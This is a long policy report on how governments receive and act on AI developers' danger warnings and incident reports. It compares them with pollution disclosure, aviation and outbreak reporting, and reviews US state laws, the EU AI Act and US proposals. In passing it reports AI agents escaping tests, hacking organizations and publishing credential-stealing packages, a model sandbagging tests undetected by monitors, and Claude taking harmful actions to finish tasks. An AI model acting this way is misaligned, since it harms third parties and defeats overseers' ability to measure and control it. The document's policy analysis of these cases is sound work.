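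The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement and cited no statute. The closest it had to a legal basis was the memorandum that the companies had signed with Trump in September, which he called "morally binding". The task force itself has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders do have some power in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for instance, chairs the FTC. But the mandate's force comes mainly from companies having seen what the government did in June.

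It also covers incidents rather than danger notifications, so a company that finds an alarming ability in a model that has harmed nobody may have nothing to report.

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, took charge of building a reporting system meant to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. If "other problems" includes test results, that system could become the first proper federal channel for danger notifications. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. These practices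 are voluntary, which seems inconsistent with a duty that is "not optional".

### What prompted each step

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What prompted it | Power it used over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Tested Mythos and met Anthropic | Anthropic's own warning | None |
| June 2 | Ordered better cyber defenses and a voluntary review process | Partly Mythos | None |
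| June 12 | Imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos | Another company's report of a jailbreak, after Anthropic declined to pause | Export licensing, with penalties |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Not public | A request, shortly after the export controls |
| Early August | Showed companies an unpublished framework | The June order | None |
| August | Took no public action on Astra | OpenAI's own warning | None |
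| October 9 | Declared incident reporting mandatory | Anthropic's incident reports | A demand with no stated penalty |

Officials used a power that Congress had designed for something else to take two of the world's most capable models offline within days of their release. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a warning can have no effect unless the government has a power designed for responding to it.

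The critics' case is stronger if they limit it to what developers themselves report. The government used outright compulsion only once in 2026, after another company tipped it off about a model that Anthropic had already let it test. When Anthropic and OpenAI gave the warnings themselves, in April and August, the visible results were tests, meetings and preparation. That is roughly what one would expect if preparing is worth doing on weaker evidence than stopping is. It could also mean that officials give a developer's warning less weight when the developer also says everything is under control.

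Amazon's tip also suggests that a government doesn't have to rely on the developer to report a danger, because customers, investors and rivals with access to a model can test its safeguards. They can't test a model that is still inside the company, though, so a government still needs the developer's notice in that case.

### Did developers become more forthcoming?

The shutdown showed that officials might use information about a model to take it off the market. This gave developers a reason to tell the government less, but there is little sign that they did. OpenAI told the White House about Astra within two months. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior in mid-September and described six more incidents. Curi and colleagues noted in October that such posts had been increasing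 for several weeks.

Anthropic also gave outsiders more access. In its assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate them independently for at least eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with METR. Anthropic's own review had already found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was sometimes willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

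The visa case is better evidence of candor than OpenAI's July admission about the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim had already disclosed the break-in. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have traced the visa applications to the company before it came forward. If so, Anthropic could have kept quiet with a fair chance of not being found out.

There are other explanations for the increase in disclosures. The companies may have had more incidents to report as their models became more capable and worked with less supervision. After the Hugging Face break-in, they knew that victims might expose them first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to tell investors about serious risks. Only this duty to investors depends on the government's power to punish silence, and it comes from securities law, not from any rule about AI.

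Almost all the disclosures were incident reports. Astra is the only clear case after June of a developer telling the government about a dangerous ability before release, and one case is too few to tell whether such notices became more or less common.

The government has since sent companies contradictory signals. It first responded publicly to Anthropic's disclosure by calling the events fraudulent and demanding that the company remedy any harm, which might make other companies hesitate to come forward. But Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. If agencies follow that advice, companies would have less to fear from reporting an accident, but they would still have no such assurance about reporting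 a dangerous test result. The advice also would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter.

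## How have warnings without enforcement power worked in other fields?

For decades, factories, accident investigators, pilots and national governments have sent warnings that the recipients could not enforce or did not have to act on. None of these arrangements is quite like an AI company notifying CAISI, but their record helps show when a warning leads to change and when it is only filed.

### Factories that must publish their pollution

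The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of chemical pollution in the United States. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The agency can fine a plant that fails to report, but the program sets no limit on how much the plant can release.

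Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. Some companies acted before anybody had read their numbers. In 1988, just as the first reports were due, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

Investors also reacted when the EPA first released the data in 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that reporting companies lost an average of about $4 million in value that day, relative to what the wider market would have predicted. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had dropped most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is probably the best evidence that publication changed what companies did. Part of the effect might be chance, though, because a company with an unusually bad first year would tend to look better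 later anyway.

Neighbors and newspapers may have added to the pressure. Sanders finds that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory added more data, an effect earlier research had not found. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied more than 25,000 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. In Campa's model, companies cut pollution in advance for fear of such coverage.

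It is harder to say how much of the reported fall was real, and how much of the real fall came from disclosure. Plants estimate many of their releases instead of measuring them, so a company can report less pollution by changing its method of estimation. When Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors, some of the large reported drops did not appear in the readings. Other pollution laws also grew stricter in the same years, and in 1991 the EPA began a separate campaign asking companies to cut 17 of the chemicals voluntarily. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, treats the common belief that disclosure caused the reductions as something to test.

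Recent totals are also hard to interpret. Plants released 3.3 billion pounds of listed chemicals in 2022, 21% less than in 2013, according to EPA (2024). But the EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes most of that decline to metal mines disposing of less waste on land, and notes that production levels and the composition of raw materials also affect the trend. The national total can therefore fall because a mine digs through different rock, even if public shaming had no effect.

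The inventory's most useful feature for AI is that every plant above the size threshold reports every year, whether or not it thinks its pollution is dangerous. This makes a missing report easy to notice, and the same would be true if AI developers had to report test results for every model. The market pressure may not carry over to AI. Investors dislike learning that a factory leaks more benzene than expected, but a model that is dangerously good at hacking is also very capable, so the news might raise its developer's share price. Officials would also have to keep the most dangerous details secret, which would weaken the public pressure that the inventory relies on.

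### Investigators whose advice the regulator must answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents on railroads, roads, pipelines and water. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings. But it cannot require anyone to carry out its recommendations, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes. Many of those recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can make rules for airlines.

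U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each of the board's recommendations to the department in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation. The department may refuse, but it must give reasons, and if it accepts, it must include a timetable. The board then publishes the exchange. The department's own policy, in an order from DOT (2026), shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

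The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can only advise, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate stays between 80.5% and 82.5% for two decades, probably because each year's figure includes all the earlier ones, so a single bad year would hardly change it.

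The rate overstates the system's success in other ways. It omits recommendations that are still open, and at the end of 2025 the board considered the response unacceptable for 60 open recommendations to the FAA alone. That year the board closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable, which is much worse than the long-run average. The rate also counts easy and hard requests equally. For example, the board asked a pipeline regulator only to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to manage safety better, and the annual report lists the bulletin's publication as a success.

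*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, reviews 25 years of the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations to the FAA. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them because the FAA's response was unacceptable, or replaced them with new ones after a later crash. Cost was a frequent reason. The board can recommend anything, but the FAA must put its rules through a cost-benefit analysis, according to a former head of the agency. In 2016 the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on all charter and similar flights. It has since repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people.

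The worst recent example is the collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington on January 29, 2025, which killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board had urged the FAA in 2008 to introduce ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told senators in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that the equipment would have given the airliner's crew 59 seconds' warning instead of 19.5. She called the accident "100% preventable."

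A working group on helicopter traffic had also warned the FAA. After an earlier near miss, it recommended moving or removing the route that the helicopter later flew, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA did neither. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes how the FAA also held data on repeated close encounters near the airport but failed to analyze it properly.

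Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, because people forget rejected advice when no crash follows. Still, the FAA could have acted on any of these warnings. It had binding authority and detailed information, and it had to answer the board's recommendations in public, yet it closed part of the route only after the collision.

The dispute over equipment continued after the deaths. In September 2026, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies about the collision unacceptable, including its reply on ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). On November 17, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft, but Congress had not yet passed a law, and the leaders were still negotiating over military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

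The board's successes often involve cheaper changes and a recipient that wants to avoid another accident. In 2025 it recorded 356 safety improvements that organizations made without a formal recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the barrier at the end of its line, Philadelphia's transit agency cut the approach speed from 15 miles per hour to 5 before the board finished its report. OpenAI's repair of the security flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent was a similar case. A request to delay a valuable model for months would be closer to the fight over ADS-B In.

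CAISI could benefit from a right to a reply like the board's. A law could require the Commerce Department to reply in writing to CAISI's findings about a dangerous model and to publish as much of the reply as security allowed. CAISI would have no veto, but officials would have to give reasons for any refusal to act. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than in aviation. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, so even a reply due within 30 days could have come after the release.

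### Pilots who report to NASA

An accident investigation starts with wreckage. To learn about mistakes that nearly caused an accident, investigators usually need somebody to admit to one.

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn TWA's.

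The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975 and promised not to punish most pilots who used it. Pilots were still reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation but had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

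A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a report. Analysts may call the pilot for more detail. They then remove identifying details and return a dated slip that proves the pilot filed. If the FAA later learns of the violation another way, it still records the violation but does not fine the pilot or suspend the license, provided the pilot filed within 10 days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

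NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and around 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. The total has since passed two million. The growth suggests that people trust the system. It also reflects pilots' self-interest, since many file a report to protect themselves against a penalty, and airlines' own reporting programs, which now pass large numbers of reports to NASA. The numbers don't show that flying became more dangerous or that every reported problem led to a repair. NASA cautions that the reports cannot measure how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

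NASA can send an alert to the FAA or a manufacturer, but it cannot make either respond. The FAA failed to use data on close encounters near Reagan National, including voluntary reports. Protecting the people who report therefore encouraged them to come forward but did not ensure that anyone acted on their reports.

The system also depends on the FAA's enforcement power, which NASA lacks. Immunity is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty. Critics who want a regulator with real power over AI and defenders who want a safe place to send warnings may both be able to get what they want, as long as different offices do the two jobs.

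The bargain would be harder to copy for AI companies. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few developers build frontier models, and a report of a model with record hacking ability would almost identify its maker. A pilot with immunity can go back to flying, but an AI company may fear a product delay more than a fine, and no government could sensibly promise to leave a dangerous model alone because its developer had been honest about it. The system would probably work better for individual employees who notice that colleagues have skipped a test or explained away a bad result.

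### Governments that report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country, come closest to a system of danger notifications. Countries rewrote them in 2005, after China hid the early spread of SARS. A government that finds an outbreak must assess whether it is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, and might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

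WHO can ask for more information, offer help, publish advice and declare an international emergency. It cannot fine a government, it needs permission to send in inspectors, and its advice to other countries is not binding. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency," but gave WHO no power to compel governments.

In March 2014, Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola. Médecins Sans Frontières called it unprecedented by the end of that month and out of control by June. WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. An independent panel later criticized WHO for the delay. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained showed officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies.

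WHO had received the warning and already had the authority to declare the emergency sooner, but it hesitated. The declaration mattered because richer and stronger governments then acted. In September, for instance, the United States announced that it would send about 3,000 troops to support the response.

WHO got its first warning of COVID-19 on December 31, 2019, when its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for confirmation the next day and got an answer on January 3, although the International Health Regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the genome became public only on January 11, when a team in Shanghai released it without permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the following day.

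WHO could not check what China told it and was reluctant to criticize a government whose cooperation it needed. But even after WHO gave a clear warning by declaring an emergency on January 30, many of its other members spent February waiting to see what would happen. Taiwanese officials, by contrast, read online rumors about Wuhan and began checking passengers on flights from the city on December 31. An unconfirmed warning was enough for a government that was ready to use it and had an easy first step available.

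In a later case, the sender of the warning did nearly everything right. On November 25, 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found a worrying new coronavirus variant, which WHO named Omicron the next day. Within hours of the announcement, Britain said it would ban flights from South Africa and five of its neighbors, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. WHO advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing."

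Governments may have hoped that travel bans would gain a little time for vaccinations. But Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples from November 19 and 23, so it had reached Europe before South Africa announced it. South Africa faced bans because it had looked hardest for the variant and found it, while countries that had it without knowing faced none.

This part of the record applies most directly to AI. WHO did not punish South Africa but could not stop others from doing so. Similarly, a gentle response from CAISI would not bind the rest of the government or an AI company's customers and competitors. A developer that tests thoroughly could be punished as South Africa was if officials restrict its models but not those of a rival that never ran the test.

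Disease outbreaks are an imperfect comparison for AI dangers because they are harder to hide. A government can't conceal an outbreak indefinitely, since cases soon show up in hospitals and at borders, but an alarming test result can stay inside an AI company.

### Which conditions made warnings work

| System | Who warns whom | What the recipient can do | Public release | Second body with power | Protection for the reporter | Verification |
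|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Plants warn the EPA and the public | Publish, and fine plants that do not report | Yes | Partly, through other pollution laws | None | Weak, since plants estimate many figures |
| NTSB | Investigators warn regulators and companies | Adopt the advice or refuse it; the Transportation Department must answer | Yes | Yes, regulators and Congress | Not needed | Strong, since the board gathers its own evidence |
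| NASA's reporting system | Pilots and other aviation staff warn NASA | Analyze reports and send alerts | Yes, without names | Yes, the FAA | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Weak, mostly follow-up calls |
| International Health Regulations | Governments warn WHO | Ask, advise and declare an emergency | Often, but sometimes late | None over governments | None that works | Weak without the government's consent |

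No single condition explains all the successes, because warnings fail at different points. Protecting the reporter matters most when nobody else knows about the danger. NASA got its reports by offering protection, and governments saw from the travel bans of 2021 what can happen without it. Protection is probably the first condition to meet for a danger notification about an unreleased model, since the other conditions only help if someone sends the warning.

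A recipient can rely more on a warning when the body issuing it has verified the evidence. The NTSB can argue with the FAA on equal terms because it has examined the evidence itself. The EPA and WHO have had to rely much more on what industrial plants and governments chose to tell them, and both have received figures or accounts that later looked too reassuring.

Public release works well when outsiders can understand the information and have some way to respond, as investors and neighbors did with pollution. It did not make the FAA require ADS-B In, which would have imposed costs on an entire industry. Changes that expensive generally require action by a body with legal power. But the FAA had that power and left it unused for 17 years after the board's 2008 advice, so such a body also needs some pressure to act.

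Critics of danger notifications are therefore right that a warning often needs enforcement power behind it. But the office that received the warning did not have to hold that power, and in aviation people reported more freely because it did not. The United States already has an office with little enforcement power to receive warnings about AI, and stronger agencies around it. It lacks a dependable promise about how those agencies will treat a company that reports a danger, and it does not require them to explain what they did with the warning.

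## Would binding legal power make notifications matter?

A law can require developers to tell the government about a danger, or it can let the government stop a dangerous model, and people who call for binding authority often confuse the two. Three American states have passed laws that require developers to report certain dangers, but none lets officials stop a model because of what it can do. The European Union requires reporting and can also restrict models, although lawyers disagree about how far either power applies inside a company's laboratory.

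### What developers must already report

The California Legislature acted first, passing *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how a March 2026 amendment aligned it with California's law. Illinois's governor signed a third law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois reporting duties begin on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 only California's were in force.

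| Law | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence | Can the receiver stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; every 3 months for summaries | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents; every 3 months for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
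| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from 2027) | The same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours for incidents; every 3 months for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not because it is dangerous |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents; any model trained with very large computing power | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" for incidents (2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code); 2 weeks for large models | 3% of yearly sales | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |

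In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. For other incidents, the 72-hour deadline in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) runs from when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. The information on fines comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and, for Illinois, from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. New York's new office will also register developers and charge them fees to pay for oversight, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

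From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement covers facts such as the company's name, addresses and major owners, so the developer of a very dangerous model could file one as easily as any other developer.

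None of the state laws specifically requires a danger notification, because an alarming test result alone does not count as a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer can count as one, but California and Illinois exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's finding that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it came largely from such tests, so a developer would probably not have to report a similar finding. The exclusion also helps by removing one reason for developers to avoid looking for deception.

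The closest the states come to a danger notification is the confidential summary that large developers must send every three months. It covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models, so officials could learn about a dangerous model that no outsider has seen. But three months is a long time, given that Astra went from first public warning to release in 27 days. A California developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company gives written notice, whereas New York's office must agree to any change. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its accompanying recommendations for California, the Institute for Law & AI identifies a more serious weakness, which is that developers must summarize only the assessments they choose to carry out, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly.

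SB 53 makes false reassurance riskier for developers. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Because a developer can be fined for lying, its statements are not quite cheap talk, even if nobody can stop the model they describe.

The size of the fine matters, however. Take a company with $50 billion in yearly sales and a one-in-ten chance of being caught. Its expected penalty for one violation in California is at most $100,000. Under the European maximum of 3% of sales, or $1.5 billion, the expected penalty is $150 million. If silence would avoid a month's delay that would cost the company $300 million, even the European fine deters it only when the chance of being caught is above one in five. American fines this small will mostly influence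 companies that already want to obey the law or fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

California's protection for employees may do more. SB 53 covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General or a federal authority that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law therefore protects the person who ran an alarming test if they report the danger, even though the company has no duty to report it. An engineer who overhears the result but does not work in risk management must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

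A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Its defenders see that as a sensible beginning. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. On this view, a report made under the law can be worth having even if it changes nothing about the model it describes. But Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its system for checking companies' claims, make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

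California Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 asks state agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI would go further and replace the summaries with quarterly risk reports, in which a company would have to disclose any conclusion that one of its models had, or would probably soon have, abilities dangerous enough to create a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to update the state within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level they last reported. This would make danger notifications a legal duty. LawAI would add a power to demand records and testimony, but not to stop a model.

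It would also apply the incident rules to every model a frontier developer builds. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is not publicly known whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in exceeded that threshold.

### Europe's power to act

The EU AI Act has a notification trigger that companies cannot rewrite. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations of training, regardless of how dangerous the developer thinks the model is. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, though, and every frontier model is likely to cross the threshold, so officials get a list of models to examine but little indication of which one should worry them.

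The duty to report serious incidents is less clear. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, certain violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products before they added rules for the underlying models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the definition would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

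OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It also has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. This is a small sample, and OpenAI may have honestly believed that the law did not cover the May incident. Still, under a binding duty to report, OpenAI reported an incident that the victim had already made public, while at least one other went unreported.

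Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the provider and, where necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No American state has a comparable power, and the federal government has only improvised one.

The Commission has not yet used this power against a frontier developer. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that had escaped their tests and hacked other organizations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents this inquiry as the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On December 6,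 the Commission's public position was that it had only asked questions and was still assessing the answers.

The companies have a serious defense, because the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. LawAI adds that the Act may cover the whole Hugging Face break-in, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during it. The Act would be harder to apply to an incident involving only internal models, which are the ones a government most needs a developer to warn it about.

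A formal investigation is likely to begin no earlier than about five months after OpenAI's July disclosure. That delay can be reasonable for an inquiry into past conduct, and the Commission could presumably move faster in an emergency. But a government that needed five months to begin would have missed the whole period between Astra's first warning and its release.

### Proposals for an American stopping power

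The most developed proposal from an AI company is Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The government could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to block the model.

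The evaluator's finding would start this process, not the developer's notification. This answers the complaint that the company judges whether it has anything to report. The developer could pay the evaluators, but only if this did not affect their independence.

TechSpot's writer mocks the thresholds, noting that a model expected to kill 49 people and cause $999 million in damage would fall below them. Any numerical limit has this problem. The way the bill counts damage may be a more serious one. Politico found that the bill's wording mirrors California's law, which counts only harm from a single incident. If the bill does the same, a model could help criminals carry out 5,000 separate attacks costing $1 million each, or $5 billion in total, without meeting the threshold.

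The draft would also stop any other federal department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause after the export controls of June 2026. The clause is still reasonable, because officials could otherwise avoid the bill's careful procedure by using a different law. It would be risky if the new procedure proved too slow or too narrow, since the government would have given up its alternatives. In October the bill was a confidential draft that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers, and a company spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals Anthropic had promoted since June.

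OpenAI's June blueprint would make federal testing before release mandatory but would not let the testers block anything. It would also replace state AI laws with federal tests and standards. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that Congress could override the state laws at once, before the federal tests and standards exist. For some years, developers might then have fewer legal duties to report than they have now.

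The same problem affects the Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that its rules for frontier models closely follow the three state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed as of July, but judged that, as written, its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

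In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, says Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. The report does not draft such a power, but it sets conditions for using one. The government would have to disclose what it had done, companies could go to court, and Congress might keep the right to overturn the decision. These conditions would apply whichever law the government used, including export controls. The Center describes two bills introduced by the summer of 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Congress had passed neither bill by October.

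In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes a much stronger system, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer planning a very large model would need permission before training it. While the regulator monitored the training, the two sides would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer could release the model only after passing.

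| Proposal | What could keep a model off the market | Who decides | Main limit on the power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing, once testing is done or the deadline has passed | The developer | Testers cannot block a release | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Potential for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Three types of danger only | Draft shown to lawmakers, October 2026 |
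| Center for American Progress | A model that threatens national security | The executive branch | Temporary, with disclosure and court review | Recommendations to Congress |
| Salvador's certification scheme | Failure to meet requirements set during training | A regulator | Requirements known before the final tests | Research proposal, 2024 |

### Abuse and error

People who fear that a government would abuse the power to block AI models for political ends can point to recent events, and the Center for American Progress adds hypothetical cases. An administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition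 of its release.

These dangers are a strong argument against a broad or secret power, but they don't show that having no statute is safer. The government stopped two models in June 2026 without any law written for the purpose, and so without any published standard or duty to explain itself. A narrow statute could leave officials less room for abuse than they have now, provided it also limited their use of other laws to get the same result.

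Court review protects companies less when the statute is vague. LawAI discusses the appeals court ruling that upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The statute covers the risk that a person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" so broadly that it could cover almost any deliberate design choice, while accepting that Anthropic had no bad motive. A company can therefore get a hearing and still lose because Congress worded the statute loosely. Published criteria, such as specific test results that justify a stop, would give judges a clearer standard to apply.

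Writing such criteria is difficult. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk" even though several duties depend on it, and that researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents count. Cyber ability is probably the best place to begin, because testers can at least observe whether a model breaks into a system.

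Officials will also make honest mistakes, stopping some safe models and allowing some dangerous ones. A temporary power limits the harm from these mistakes. In the invented figures from the discussion of game theory, releasing a dangerous model causes 100 units of harm and stopping a release causes 5. If officials put the chance of danger at 4%, release has an expected loss of 4 and a permanent stop has a loss of 5, so a government with only those two choices should allow the release. A short hold that causes 1 unit of harm, and gives testers time to find out whether the model is dangerous, would lower the expected loss to 1.2. That is the 1 unit from the hold plus a 4% chance of the 5 units from a full stop. Even if the tests missed a quarter of dangerous models, the expected loss would be 2.15.

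With perfect tests, a hold is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between about 1% and 80%. Most danger notifications will probably fall in that range, since developers usually report that they cannot rule out a danger. This is a good reason to prefer a temporary power to a permanent one, but only if testers can learn something during the hold. A hold that ends with the same uncertainty causes a loss of 1 with no benefit, and officials will be tempted to extend it.

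### Speed and the Constitution

American agencies often work too slowly for a technology that changes in weeks. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that rulemaking procedures may prove too burdensome for AI. Time limits can help, but the law must also specify what happens when they expire. Salvador recounts that the Food and Drug Administration originally had only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

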